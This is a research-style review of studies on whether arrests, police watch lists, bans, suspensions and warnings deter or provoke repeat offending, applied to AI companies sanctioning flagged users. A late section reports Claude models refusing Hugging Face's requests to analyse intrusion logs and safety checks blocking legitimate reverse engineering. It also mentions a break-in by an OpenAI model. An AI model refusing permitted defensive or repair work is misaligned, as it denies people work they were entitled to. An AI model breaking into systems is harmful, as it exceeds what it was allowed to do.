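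That conclusion is plausible but stated a little too confidently. The researchers interviewed only 115 of the 306, including 28 from the released group and 30 from the court group, and a moderate rise in offending could easily go undetected in samples that small. They also inferred the closer watching from the gap between arrests and self-reports instead of measuring it. Some officers ignored the random assignments and sent too many young people with earlier arrests to court. Adjusting for this narrowed the gap in arrests but didn't close it.

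Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014), in *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*, studied the same question among 1,249 young people in Chicago, 58 of whom were arrested for the first time during the study. The researchers matched 43 of these with 126 young people who had not been arrested but had similar personal traits, families, friends and neighborhoods. A first arrest made both later offending and later arrests more likely. The effect on later arrests was substantially larger, and most of it remained after the researchers accounted for the effect on offending. They concluded that an arrest leads to further punishment by the authorities ("secondary sanctioning") as well as further offending ("secondary deviance").

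This is probably the most direct evidence that both processes occur, but it depends on 43 people. Matching also can't rule out that police were already watching some of them. A boy who lives on a heavily patrolled street is more likely to be arrested once and more likely to be arrested again, whether or not the first arrest changes how police treat him.

A larger study, *Under the Radar or Under Arrest* (Beardslee, Miltimore and colleagues, 2019), recruited boys to make the comparison fair. It compared 532 boys in California who had just been arrested for the first time with 99 who admitted to similar offenses but had never been arrested. Six months later, the boys whose cases officials had handled most leniently reported less offending than before, while those who had gone through the most formal process reported more violence. Yet all the groups of arrested boys were more likely than the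 comparison group to be arrested later in the study, even after the researchers accounted for the offenses the boys reported. Someone looking only at arrests would conclude that even the mildest response had backfired, although the boys who received it reported offending less.

But closer watching doesn't explain the whole effect. In *The Unintended Consequences of Being Stopped or Arrested*, another matched study, young people whom police had stopped or arrested later reported more delinquency than similar young people who had no contact with police. Closer watching can't directly inflate self-reports. The Campbell experiments also support this conclusion, because court processing had about as large an average effect on self-reported offenses as on the share of teenagers who offended again, though the self-report estimate was imprecise.

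The safest reading is that arrest records exaggerate backfire by an unknown amount. An AI company's count of repeat violations could also exaggerate it when the company applies a stricter filter to flagged accounts.

### Chicago's list of likely victims and shooters

The studies of teenagers began with acts the police believed a person had already committed. A flag on an AI account is often closer to a forecast of what the user might do. At least two American police agencies have acted on forecasts about individuals.

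In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom it considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence. A statistical model gave people higher scores if they had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with someone who had been arrested with such a person. The model estimated the risk of becoming a victim and was not designed to identify likely killers. The department told district commanders to act on the list but gave them little guidance on how. Most had their officers make contact with the people on it.

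*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. Over the following year, people on the list were about 50% more likely to have at least one street contact on file, although officers may also have become more careful about filing reports on them. They were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

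That last figure comes from only nine people on the list and five in the matched group. It was also the one statistically significant result among the five outcomes the researchers tested. Five tests give more chances for a false positive than one, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested only that outcome.

If the effect is real, the list may have provoked shootings or helped police solve them. Saunders and colleagues found little evidence that it provoked them. The police officers they interviewed were usually frank about the program's problems, but none described a surge in violence by people on the list. The extra street contacts explained almost none of the extra arrests. The dates of the shootings were no help, because the records gave a date for only five of the nine cases. The police had a simpler explanation: after a shooting, they checked the list for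 possible suspects. Saunders and colleagues thought this was more likely, but they didn't rule out that the list had provoked shootings.

Some of those arrests may have done good, since a list can help detectives find the right person. But if police look first at people on a list, a gunman who isn't on it has a better chance of getting away, and the list seems more accurate than it is. An AI company would have the same problem if it searched flagged accounts first when investigating a piece of malware. The developers of the Chicago model later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that count includes arrests, the way police used the list would have raised it.

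Chicago was not a fair test of warning people or helping them, because the police made little use of the list for either. Nobody mentioned it in more than two thirds of the 48 management presentations the researchers observed, and only one district formally offered services to the people on it. According to Fortune (2016), John Hollywood, one of the researchers, blamed the failure more on poor implementation than on prediction itself. The department has since abandoned the list, according to Just Tech's *CPD Decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’*.

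### Pasco County's "prolific offenders"

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of "prolific offenders" it thought likely to commit more crimes, and watched them more closely by repeatedly sending deputies to their homes. *Targeted*, a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), found that the wider program had targeted almost 1,000 people in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18. Deputies had made more than 12,500 visits.

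A computer produced an initial pool of names, and analysts chose about 100 people from it. People gained points for every arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Their scores also rose if they missed a court date or appeared in at least five police reports, including as a witness or victim. The visits could produce this kind of record. Deputies wrote tickets for missing house numbers and overgrown grass. A former corporal told the reporters that some people failed to pay the fines, which led to warrants for their arrest. Deputies arrested one target's father for missing a hearing over a citation that he said he had never received.

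The office later adopted a different program, whose scoring tool made the loop even more direct by counting contact with the office's own deputies as a risk factor, according to an assessment on the Southern Poverty Law Center's website. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it treated every request blocked by a stricter filter as new evidence that the user needed that filter.

The sheriff's office defended the program in statements that the newspaper published in *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*. It described the visits as ordinary police work and argued that people were on the list because of their long criminal histories. It said the scoring reduced bias because it ignored race and gender. It also credited the program with a 35.6% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019, including a 74.4% fall in home burglaries. The newspaper replied that property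 crime had fallen at similar rates across the area's eight largest police agencies, and that violent crime had risen only in Pasco. The office attributed part of that rise to its success in encouraging people to report rape, which is an argument that recorded crime can grow because detection has improved.

These figures can't show whether the program backfired. County crime totals include offenses by hundreds of thousands of people who were never on the list, and neither the newspaper nor the sheriff's office compared the targets with similar people whom deputies left alone. The families' stories are good evidence that visits led to citations and arrests, but not of how often. Slides on the National Academies website describe further police action against people on the list as low on average, but also mention the reports of harassment.

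Four residents sued, and the case ended in December 2024, shortly before trial. *Settlement Agreement and Release* includes the sheriff's statement that he had ended the program and his promise not to start a similar one. It also acknowledges that deputies' visits to the residents' homes went beyond what the law allows an officer who simply knocks on a door, and interfered with family life. A fund for Florida sheriffs paid the residents $105,000. Wilson (2024), writing for the law firm that represented the residents, described the acknowledgment in *Case Closed* as an admission that the program violated the Constitution. However, the sheriff denied liability in the agreement, and the court had already found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face.

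### How to tell the two apart

Random assignment alone doesn't remove the effect of closer watching. The California experiment assigned most of its participants at random, and its arrest figures were still misleading. An AI company would have the same problem if it warned a random half of a group of users and then ran a stricter filter on the users it warned.

The solution is to randomize the warning and the filter separately. Suppose that a warning really does work, and lowers the true rate of violations from 10% to 8%. With the same invented detection rates as before, the company would record these rates:

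| | Ordinary filter (catches 30%) | Strict filter (catches 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Warning | 2.4% | 7.2% |

If the company compared warned users under the strict filter with unwarned users under the ordinary one, the warning would appear to raise violations from 3% to 7.2%. Comparing users under the same filter correctly shows that the warning reduces violations by one fifth. The strict filter would have to record violations silently during the trial, because blocking more requests is itself a kind of sanction that users may react to.

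Even this trial would have to leave out credible threats, and it would miss users who moved to another service or an unlinked account. It would also work only if staff followed the assignments, and some of the California officers did not.

When researchers can't randomize, they can compare people on either side of a threshold. Saunders and colleagues hoped to do this in Chicago after the police refused to randomize. The department had planned to include the 20 highest-scoring people in each district and everyone whose score exceeded 500. But officials used their own judgment, so many people with similar scores ended up in different groups for reasons the researchers couldn't fully observe, and the researchers had to use matching instead.

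AI companies could apply a threshold more consistently because software can enforce it. But crossing the threshold often triggers both a sanction and closer monitoring, so a jump in recorded violations there could come from either. To tell which, the company would need to monitor users on both sides equally for a while, and the result would still apply only to people near the threshold.

Equal monitoring is easier for an AI company than for a police force. Police can't go back and watch a past month with more officers, but a company that stores conversations can run old ones from flagged and unflagged accounts through the same filter. It could also ask reviewers to judge a random sample without telling them which accounts were flagged. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since staff would read more conversations by people who had done nothing suspicious.

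Even with the same filter, detection rates can differ, because people who have received a warning may learn to phrase their requests more carefully. If flagged users kept violating at 10% but disguised their requests so well that the filter caught only 15% of them, their recorded rate would be 1.5%, half that of other users, and the company would think it had deterred them. Reviewers might spot some of the disguised requests, but they would still miss anything that happened on accounts the company didn't know about.

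Measuring harm outside the service avoids this problem, at least in principle. Researchers could survey former users or, with permission, check court records. But many people won't answer a survey. The California researchers reached only 38% of their participants, mostly because the others had moved. A banned user also has little reason to help the company that banned them. Anonymous accounts would be hard to link to court records. If the company had reported some users to police, their arrest records would again reflect closer watching.

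The ideal outcome to measure is one that doesn't depend on how closely anyone is watching. In Chicago, gunshot injuries came close, because someone who has been shot usually ends up in a hospital whether or not their name is on a list. But an injury shows that a person was in danger, not that they were dangerous to others. For AI misuse, reports from victims of fraud or hacking might serve a similar purpose, though victims rarely know which chatbot the attacker used, let alone which account.

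## How sanctions seen as unfair produce defiance

Some people behave worse after a sanction, and anger at unfair treatment is one possible reason. Studies of arrests and website bans have found average effects ranging from a modest improvement to a modest deterioration, although some people's behavior got much worse. Weak ties to the authority behind the sanction, or to ordinary life, help predict who reacts badly. Few researchers asked people whether they thought the sanction was fair, so the role of unfairness is less certain.

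### Who gets worse, in theory

In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, the criminologist Sherman (1993) tried to explain why punishment reduces crime in some cases, increases it in others and often makes no difference. He argued that people become defiant when four things are true at once. They think the sanction is unfair. They have weak ties to the authority that imposed it, or to the community that authority represents. They feel that the sanction condemns them as a person and not just what they did. They refuse to admit the shame it makes them feel.

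Shame drives the process in this theory. People who admit that they are ashamed may recognize that they hurt someone and try not to do it again, while people who can't admit it may protect themselves by getting angry, treat the punishment as an attack, and retaliate. Strong relationships make this reaction less likely because people don't want to damage them.

*Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* (Bouffard and Piquero, 2010) was one of the first attempts to test all four conditions together. It used interviews and police records for 212 men born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia and had at least one contact with police. The men described how police had treated them during their first contact. The table compares what Sherman's theory predicts for each group with the share who had further contact with police.

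| How the man saw his first police contact | Men | Predicted effect | Had further police contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 109 | Deterrence | 52% |
| Unfair, strong ties | 57 | Deterrence or none | 61% |
| Unfair, weak ties, accepted shame | 34 | Deterrence or none | 79% |
| Unfair, weak ties, denied shame | 12 | Defiance | 67% |

Men who felt unfairly treated and had weak ties did worst, as Sherman would expect, but denying shame didn't seem to matter in the way he predicted. The last group had only 12 men, too few to settle the question, and two more reoffenders would have given it the highest rate in the table. The measures were also crude. Bouffard and Piquero counted a man as having strong ties if he had finished high school, and as denying shame if he said that he had feared nothing after the police contact. Later events may also have made men with long records remember their first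 encounter more bitterly. And because the outcome was police contact, some of the difference may exist because police watched some men more closely.

Reactance, the urge to reassert a lost freedom, doesn't require shame or weak ties. According to the theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, the urge should be stronger when the freedom matters more to people, and weaker when defying the restriction would have serious consequences for them. The strongest reaction should therefore come from a person who uses a chatbot all day and has little to lose by breaking its rules. That person wants to make the forbidden request again, which is very different from wanting to hurt someone.

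The criminologist John Braithwaite's 1989 theory of *reintegrative shaming* distinguishes two ways of expressing disapproval. Reintegrative shaming condemns the act but lets the person back into the community afterwards. Stigmatizing shaming condemns the person as well, which Braithwaite expected to weaken their remaining ties to the community and lead to more crime. People with strong ties are more likely to be shamed in the reintegrative way. An AI company could apply the theory by naming the request that broke a rule and giving a date when full access will return. A permanent ban with no explanation is closer to stigmatizing.

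Braithwaite (2018) later argued that under most conditions punishment provokes defiance more than it deters, and that deterrence is a weak strategy that should be tried after somewhat better ones have failed. Sherman concluded more narrowly that making sanctions fairer would reduce crime more than making them harsher.

### Arrests for domestic violence

Between 1981 and 1991, researchers and police in six American cities and counties ran experiments in which they chose at random whether to arrest someone suspected of a minor domestic assault (National Institute of Justice, 2001). In the first experiment, in Minneapolis, officers responded to 314 incidents by arresting the suspect, ordering one person to leave, or advising the couple. Arrest cut repeat offenses against the same victim by about half over six months. A federal task force then recommended arrest as the preferred response nationwide.

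The five later experiments had less consistent results. A review of all six, which Sherman co-wrote, found that arrested suspects reoffended more than suspects who weren't arrested in three places and less in the other three.

Some of the best-known evidence that arrest can backfire comes from a Milwaukee experiment with 1,200 cases, reported in *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* (Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues, 1992). Police held some suspects until morning unless they could post bail, released others soon after arrest, and only warned the rest. Arrest made no difference overall, but it increased repeat violence among suspects who were unemployed or unmarried. The effect also depended on employment in some of the other places studied, where arrest reduced repeat violence by men with jobs but had no effect on men without jobs or increased their repeat violence.

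This fits defiance theory, because a job and a marriage are ties to ordinary life. A simpler explanation is that a man with a job has more to lose from a second arrest. That would explain why arrest deterred employed men, but not why it made unemployed men more violent. However, chance decided who was arrested but not who had a job, so unemployed suspects may also have differed from the others in drinking, age or criminal history, any of which could have changed how they reacted.

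The differences between cities were less reliable than they first appeared. The research teams had used different definitions of an eligible case and different measures of repeat violence. For the National Institute of Justice, Maxwell, Garner and Fagan combined 4,032 incidents from the five later experiments and applied the same measures throughout. In interviews with victims, about 36% of arrested men were reported to have been aggressive toward the same woman again, compared with 48% of those who weren't arrested. Police records showed a smaller reduction that wasn't statistically significant. The effect did not differ significantly between cities, and the researchers found no overall sign that arrest made men more aggressive.

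Together, the experiments suggest that arrest prevented some violence on average. But later work on the pooled data again found that arrest affected unemployed and employed suspects differently. An arrest policy could therefore help most victims while putting the partners of some unemployed men in more danger.

None of this shows that the men who got worse felt unfairly treated. The closest evidence is a 1997 analysis by Paternoster and colleagues, which Bouffard and Piquero summarize. Among men arrested for domestic assault, those who thought the police had treated them unfairly were more likely to assault again. But men who blame others for their behavior may be more likely both to call the police unfair and to hit their partners again, so the sense of unfairness might not have caused the violence.

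### Temporary bans on Wikipedia and Zhihu

Website bans are closer than jail sentences to what AI companies do, since the user only loses access to a service. In *Social Media Moderations, User Ban, and Content Generation*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues cite an earlier study of editors whom Wikipedia had blocked. Of these, 18% broke the rules again and 30% left the site. That earlier study was descriptive, so it can't show how many would have done either without a block.

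Zhang and colleagues followed 34,258 active users of Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, from September 2020 to January 2021. Zhihu temporarily banned about a fifth of them in that time. The bans lasted from one day to two weeks, and everyone could see them on the user's profile. The researchers compared the change in each banned user's activity after the first ban with the change among unbanned users over the same weeks.

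Banned users came back and posted more. *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026), a summary from Purdue University's Mitch Daniels School of Management, reports that the team's later analysis found their answers were also shorter, more negative, less logical and less relevant to the question. The reaction was strongest after the first ban and had mostly faded by the third. This may be because people get used to bans, or because the angriest users left before receiving a third.

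The size of the increase is unclear. The university's summary gives about 12.7 extra answers in the six weeks after the first ban, whereas the earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues reports an increase of about 13%. The average user in the sample posted only about four answers in six weeks, so 12.7 more would roughly quadruple that number, while 13% would add about half an answer. The percentage is easier to believe, and the summary may have misreported it as a count. The researchers' results also changed on one measure of quality. Answers became less subjective after a ban in the early paper, but more subjective in the later analysis.

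Users who had earned a badge or had an answer highlighted by Zhihu responded differently to a ban. They posted less, and their posts were better and more appropriate. The researchers think that recognition made these users feel like members of the community, so they took the ban as "tough love". Sherman's theory would predict this response from people with strong ties to the authority. But Zhihu gives badges to people who already write good answers and who have a reputation to protect, so giving a badge to a resentful user might not have the same effect.

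The Zhihu results are good evidence that a ban can irritate people without making them dangerous, since a bad-tempered answer to a question is only a nuisance. Users may also have had a backlog of things to post after several days of silence, which would explain some of the extra answers without reactance.

### Reddit's 2020 mass ban

In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 of its forums (subreddits) because of persistent hate speech and abuse. Members kept their accounts and could post elsewhere on the site. The ban punished whole groups, including members who had followed the rules and might reasonably have thought it unfair.

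In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) tracked 16,540 regular members of 15 of the closed subreddits for seven months before and after the ban, and compared them with a similar number of users of large subreddits that stayed open. Software rated each comment's toxicity, roughly how rude or abusive it was, from 0 to 1.

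About 15.6% of the affected members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with about 2% of the comparison group. Those who left had been more toxic than average. Those who stayed became only slightly less toxic, by 4.1% on average. But about 5% became much more toxic. Their toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1, which is about 70% of the average score before the ban, though not necessarily of their own earlier scores.

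Some of these extreme changes would have happened anyway, because a person's average can jump if they post only a few comments. Cima and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the users who stayed active and got similar results. Very large changes were also much rarer in the comparison group, which makes the ban a likely cause, though the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the pandemic were also changing what people argued about that summer. The damage was limited, because most users who became more toxic did not also start posting much more. Only 16% of those who stayed increased both their toxicity and their activity.

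*Not Everyone Feels the Same* (Fan, Jang and Lee, 2025) examines 1,798 members who had posted at least three highly toxic comments before the same ban. In the three months afterwards, the share of their comments that were toxic fell for 81.3% of members and rose for 18.7%. Nearly half stopped posting toxic comments completely.

These figures make the ban look more effective than it probably was. Fan and colleagues had no comparison group, and they chose people whose behavior had recently been at its worst. The group also wrote about 82% fewer comments after the ban. Someone who posts twice in three months has few chances to be toxic, so many of those who "stopped" may just have commented less.

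People who posted often, wrote long comments or devoted a large share of their comments to the closed subreddit were more likely to get worse. Fan and colleagues attribute this to reactance, since these users had lost something they cared about. People who took part in few other subreddits tended to improve, perhaps because those with no obvious alternative persuade themselves that a restriction is reasonable. All the characteristics the researchers measured explained only about 7% of the variation in how users changed, so they would poorly predict who will react badly.

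The Zhihu study found nearly the opposite about committed users. Less engaged users posted more after a ban, while more engaged users did not. Zhang and colleagues had expected this because engaged users have more to lose by breaking the rules again. Reactance theory fits both results, so it is less useful for predicting what flagged AI users will do. Sherman's theory may reconcile them, because a Zhihu badge ties a user to the company that imposed the ban, while devotion to a banned subreddit ties a user to a group that Reddit has just expelled.

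### Who sends the notice and what it says

If sanctions that seem unfair provoke defiance, explaining them better should reduce it. According to the idea of *procedural justice*, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, people obey rules more readily when they see them as legitimate and fairly enforced. A user might accept a ban they dislike if they understand the reason and have had a chance to respond.

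*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million cases between 2021 and 2025 in which Reddit moderators told users why they had removed a post. It sorted the senders by username into bots, individual moderators and shared "modteam" accounts, then estimated how likely each user was to have withdrawn (posted far less), resisted (kept having posts removed) or complied (did neither).

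Users complied most and withdrew least when the message came from a bot, and withdrew most when it came from a shared account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated message less personally, while a shared account seems neither human nor automated and makes them feel that nobody will listen to an appeal. Differences in resistance were negligible, so the sender seems to have more effect on whether people leave than on whether they resist.

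Moderators don't assign cases to bots at random. More than half of the bots' messages were about "account issues", such as an account being too new, which hardly anyone would take as an accusation. The gap remained when the researchers compared users who had broken the same kind of rule, and it was largest for harmful or illegal posts. But human moderators may still get the harder cases within each category.

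Users also resisted less after messages with a warm tone or a clear statement of cause and effect, and more after long messages. The link between length and resistance was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal posts as for account issues. Zhou and colleagues think a long justification makes the accusation feel more serious. Moderators might just as plausibly write at length to the people already causing the most trouble. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish cause and effect.

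Reasoned explanations were associated with less resistance when a post had the wrong format, but with more when the problem was the account itself. An explanation may help mainly when it tells people how to fix something. A user can act on "Put the date in the title", but one whose account is too new can only wait. If so, an AI company could help a programmer by explaining which part of a request looked like an attack and how to show that the work is authorized. A notice that only mentions "suspicious activity" gives an innocent person nothing to correct. However, more detail would also help people evade detection, so companies have a real reason to be vague.

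### When false positives could cancel the benefit

Dangerous users are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags harmless people. In a made-up example, 100 of a company's 1,000,000 users will do serious harm if nobody intervenes. Its detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or 9,999 people. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users is dangerous.

Now suppose that the company sanctions everyone it flags, and that this stops 18 of the 90 dangerous users. If the sanction also provokes 18 of the 9,999 harmless users into doing equal harm, the company has achieved nothing:

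break-even backfire rate = 18 ÷ 9,999 ≈ 0.18%

A backfire rate of one in 556 would be alarmingly hard to notice, but it is high compared with the share of users who are dangerous, which is only 0.01% in this example. To reach that rate, the sanction would have to make a harmless person 18 times as likely to do serious harm as the average user. It is hard to believe that a warning email could do that, but easier to believe that a police visit could if it makes someone lose their job.

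The calculation also assumes that every harm is equally bad. Someone who reacts to an unfair ban is more likely to send abusive messages or share ways around the filter than to attack a stranger. If preventing one dangerous user's harm is worth 100 typical backfires, the break-even rate rises to 18%:

break-even rate = (users stopped × harm prevented per user) ÷ (users wrongly sanctioned × harm per backfire)

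In the Reddit study, 5% of users became much more toxic. That share would be far above the 0.18% threshold, but a company that applied it directly to violence would greatly overestimate the danger, because a rude comment is not equivalent to a violent crime.

Other omissions make the sanction look better than it is. Some of the 72 dangerous users who weren't stopped might become more dangerous. If five of them each did as much additional harm as stopping one user prevents, the net benefit would fall from 18 to 13 and the break-even rate to 0.13%. Wrongly sanctioned people also lose work, money and peace of mind even if they never retaliate. But the example also leaves out the benefit from people who behave better because they have heard that the company bans users.

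Careful review would help more than refining these estimates. If staff dismissed nine out of ten wrong flags and kept all the correct ones, the company would sanction about 1,000 harmless people instead of 9,999, and the break-even rate would rise to 1.8%. In practice, staff would probably also dismiss some flags on dangerous users.

Sherman's theory doesn't predict that most wrongly flagged people will become defiant, even if they feel unfairly treated. Many have jobs, families and friends, and they may feel little shame about an accusation they know to be false. But most are only customers of the AI company, so their ties to it are weak. Sherman's definition of defiance concerns offending against the community that imposed the sanction, so a defiant user might target the company or its rules and leave everyone else alone.

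### Developers flagged for "cyber abuse"

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how some wrongly flagged AI users react. People had been using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for *reverse engineering*, which means taking a product's software apart to learn how the product works. Some wanted to repair devices their manufacturers had abandoned or to remove advertising from their televisions. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that safety checks had stopped several Claude users from doing this work, and that OpenAI had warned Codex users or restricted their accounts.

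One of them, a security researcher who posts as log4j, had used OpenAI's tools to study a Samsung television. OpenAI closed the account for "cyber abuse" on October 23, two days after log4j publicly described the project, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The researcher also lost about $500 in credit. Log4j denied using the service to find malicious vulnerabilities or build tools for attacking them, and other developers also protested.

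Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that Codex users were free to do reverse engineering. Eleven days after the ban, the company emailed log4j to apologize, admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restored it. Most wrongly banned users can't expect this much, and the public attention may well have helped log4j.

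Koebler and 凤凰网 describe users getting angry, complaining publicly and talking of leaving. The technology commentator Andrew Curran predicted that the restrictions would lead more people to cancel their subscriptions. Some users said they were switching to models they could run on their own computers, where no company can close their account. Neither report describes anyone responding by breaking into a system or helping someone else do so.

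The AI company Hugging Face also switched models while investigating a break-in by an OpenAI model, 凤凰网 reports. Claude models refused many of its requests because the records of the break-in looked like an attack. The refusals made it harder for staff to defend their systems, so they used an open model on their own machines to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

These cases are weak evidence of how often flags backfire. People who complain under a recognizable name tend to be confident that they did nothing wrong, and security researchers' careers depend on staying within the law. Anyone who turned to criminal hacking out of resentment would have good reason not to tell a journalist.

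## How warnings and suspensions deter repeat violations

In most experiments on websites, people broke fewer rules after a warning or a longer suspension, although the reductions were often small or short-lived. The largest experiments compared long suspensions with short ones, so they can't show whether suspending people works better than taking no action.

### Certainty, speed and severity

Deterrence theory holds that a punishment prevents more crime when it is more certain, quicker and more severe. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, who set out an early version in 1764, thought that certainty and speed mattered more than harshness. In the simplest form of the theory, a person refrains from an act when

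benefit of the act < believed chance of getting caught × cost of the punishment

Suppose a chatbot user values a forbidden answer at 5, on some scale, and their account at 100. If they think the company has a 2% chance of noticing the request, their expected loss is only 2, so they go ahead. Doubling the penalty raises the expected loss to 4, which is still too low to stop them. Keeping the original penalty but raising the believed chance of detection to 20% makes it 20, more than the answer is worth to them. Faster penalties also deter more, because people tend to care less about losses that are far off.

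Deterrence depends on how likely a person thinks detection is, and the true detection rate matters only if it affects that belief. A first warning can therefore deter someone even if it carries no penalty, because a user who thought their conversations were private learns that the company can see them and has noticed this one. A fifth warning adds much less, and someone who has broken the rules fifty times and received two warnings may even have learned that detection is unlikely.

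Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues write in *Short of Suspension* that a warning can deter people only if they notice it, understand it, come to see the behavior as riskier, and know how to avoid the punishment. Even then, they may keep offending but do so less often or less seriously, which criminologists call *restrictive deterrence*. Most online experiments look for this more modest effect.

### Longer suspensions on Roblox

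The gaming platform Roblox ran two very large experiments on suspension length, which its researchers Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025) describe in *In Suspense About Suspensions?* The experiments ran for 26 days in the summer of 2024 and included only users aged 13 or over. Each case began with a report from another user, which software and human moderators reviewed. If they found a violation, Roblox randomly assigned the length of the suspension.

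In the first experiment, Roblox suspended 511,304 users for either one hour or one day. None had committed another violation in the past month. By the end of the experiment, 27.0% of the one-hour group and 25.2% of the one-day group had broken a rule again, a relative reduction of 6.7%. The second experiment included 262,745 users on their second violation in a month. Among them, 47.2% reoffended after a one-day suspension and 43.4% after a three-day suspension, a relative reduction of 8.1%.

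The benefit of the longer suspensions shrank over the following weeks. The table shows the share of users who had reoffended by each point after their suspension began.

| Days since suspension began | First experiment: 1 hour | First experiment: 1 day | Second experiment: 1 day | Second experiment: 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| 14 | 30.8% | 29.0% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
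| 21 | 38.6% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 60.1% |

Most of the benefit of longer suspensions seems to have come early, although Gleason and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted at least three weeks. The groups with shorter suspensions had still reoffended more by then, but the figures are cumulative, so less reoffending in the first week would keep the gap open even if the longer suspension had no effect afterwards. In the first experiment, the share of people who had reoffended rose slightly more between days 7 and 21 in the one-day group than in the one-hour group (18.8 percentage points against 18.1). This comparison is rough because the later figures leave out people whom Roblox suspended near the end of the experiment.

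Fear may not explain all of the early benefit, since nobody can break rules from a suspended account. If the suspensions had kept people off Roblox entirely, nobody in the one-day group would have reoffended while suspended, a 100% reduction compared with the one-hour group. The actual reduction was 33%. As a hypothetical example, if 30 of every 1,000 people in the one-hour group reoffended that day, about 20 of every 1,000 in the one-day group did so while suspended.

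Suspended users probably kept breaking the rules from other accounts. Roblox tries to link all of a person's accounts, and the researchers counted violations on any of them. In the second experiment, the reduction was even smaller, at 26%, while only the longer suspension was in force. Moderators may also have handled some reports late and recorded old behavior as new, but that seems unlikely to explain such small reductions. Any violations on accounts that Roblox failed to link would make the true reductions smaller still.

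There is also some evidence that the longer suspension deterred violations rather than just reducing playing time. In the first experiment, the one-day and one-hour groups were both active on about 11.2 days, and their total time on Roblox didn't differ significantly. The one-day group seems to have played about as much while breaking fewer rules. Other users also filed 4.6% fewer reports against the one-day group, although the second experiment found no clear difference in reports.

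The longer suspension helped in every group the researchers examined. The next table divides users in the first experiment by how many times they had previously broken the rules.

| Earlier violations | Reoffended after 1 hour | Reoffended after 1 day | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.2% | 1.6 points | 12.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 1.9 points | 9.0% |
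| 5 or more | 41.5% | 39.7% | 1.8 points | 4.4% |

First-time violators had the largest relative reduction in reoffending, which fits the idea that they learn more from a sanction than frequent violators do. But for every 1,000 people suspended, the longer suspension stopped 16 to 19 from reoffending, whatever their history. The relative reduction is larger for first-time violators mostly because few of them reoffend anyway. First-time violators also spent 5.1% less time on Roblox after the longer suspension, so some may have broken fewer rules because they played less.

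Both experiments compared two levels of the same sanction, with no unsanctioned group, so they cannot show whether the sanction itself reduced reoffending. In the first experiment, 27.0% of users reoffended after Roblox's shorter suspension and 25.2% after the longer one. If only 20% would have reoffended without a suspension, both suspensions increased reoffending, though the longer one did so by less. If 35% would have reoffended anyway, both reduced it.

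The one-hour suspension began when a moderator acted, even if the user was offline, so users who were asleep might lose no playing time. They still had to acknowledge a notice when they logged back in. For these users, the first experiment came close to comparing a suspension with a warning.

Longer suspensions may not always deter better. Roblox tested suspensions of three days at most. Gleason and colleagues cite research in which more severe school suspensions failed to deter students and may have made younger ones behave worse. They also cite reviews of offline crime that found little sign that harsher punishment deters more.

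### Warnings compared with silence

Yildirim and colleagues tested warnings on Twitter in the summer of 2020. They found recently created accounts that had posted hateful words, waited for Twitter to suspend some of them, and identified followers who often used such words. They then randomly assigned 4,327 followers of 27 suspended accounts to receive one of six public warnings or no message. The warnings mentioned the suspended account and told the followers that they could lose their own accounts for the same reason.

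Before the warnings, on average, about 7% of each follower's tweets contained a hateful word. In the week afterwards, the share fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 10%, among followers who received a warning, compared with those who didn't. The effect had faded a month later, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021).

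A polite message that acknowledged the user's right to free expression seemed to work best, with a reduction of 15 to 20%. The two messages about what users would lose if suspended seemed to work worst, and neither had a statistically significant effect on its own. The differences between the six messages were too uncertain to rank them confidently. But if people changed mainly because they feared punishment, the messages about suspension would probably have done better. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language.

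The researchers looked for a backlash and didn't find one. None of the six messages increased hateful language on average, after either one week or four. The effect didn't differ detectably between anonymous and named users, or between people with many followers and those with few. A small number of people could still have become more hateful without changing these averages. Because the researchers counted words from a fixed list, they would also have missed anyone who switched to an insult that wasn't on it.

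Yildirim and colleagues sent their warnings from accounts that had about 100 followers and looked like they belonged to concerned strangers. They thought a warning from Twitter itself might provoke a different reaction, and urged the company to test this.

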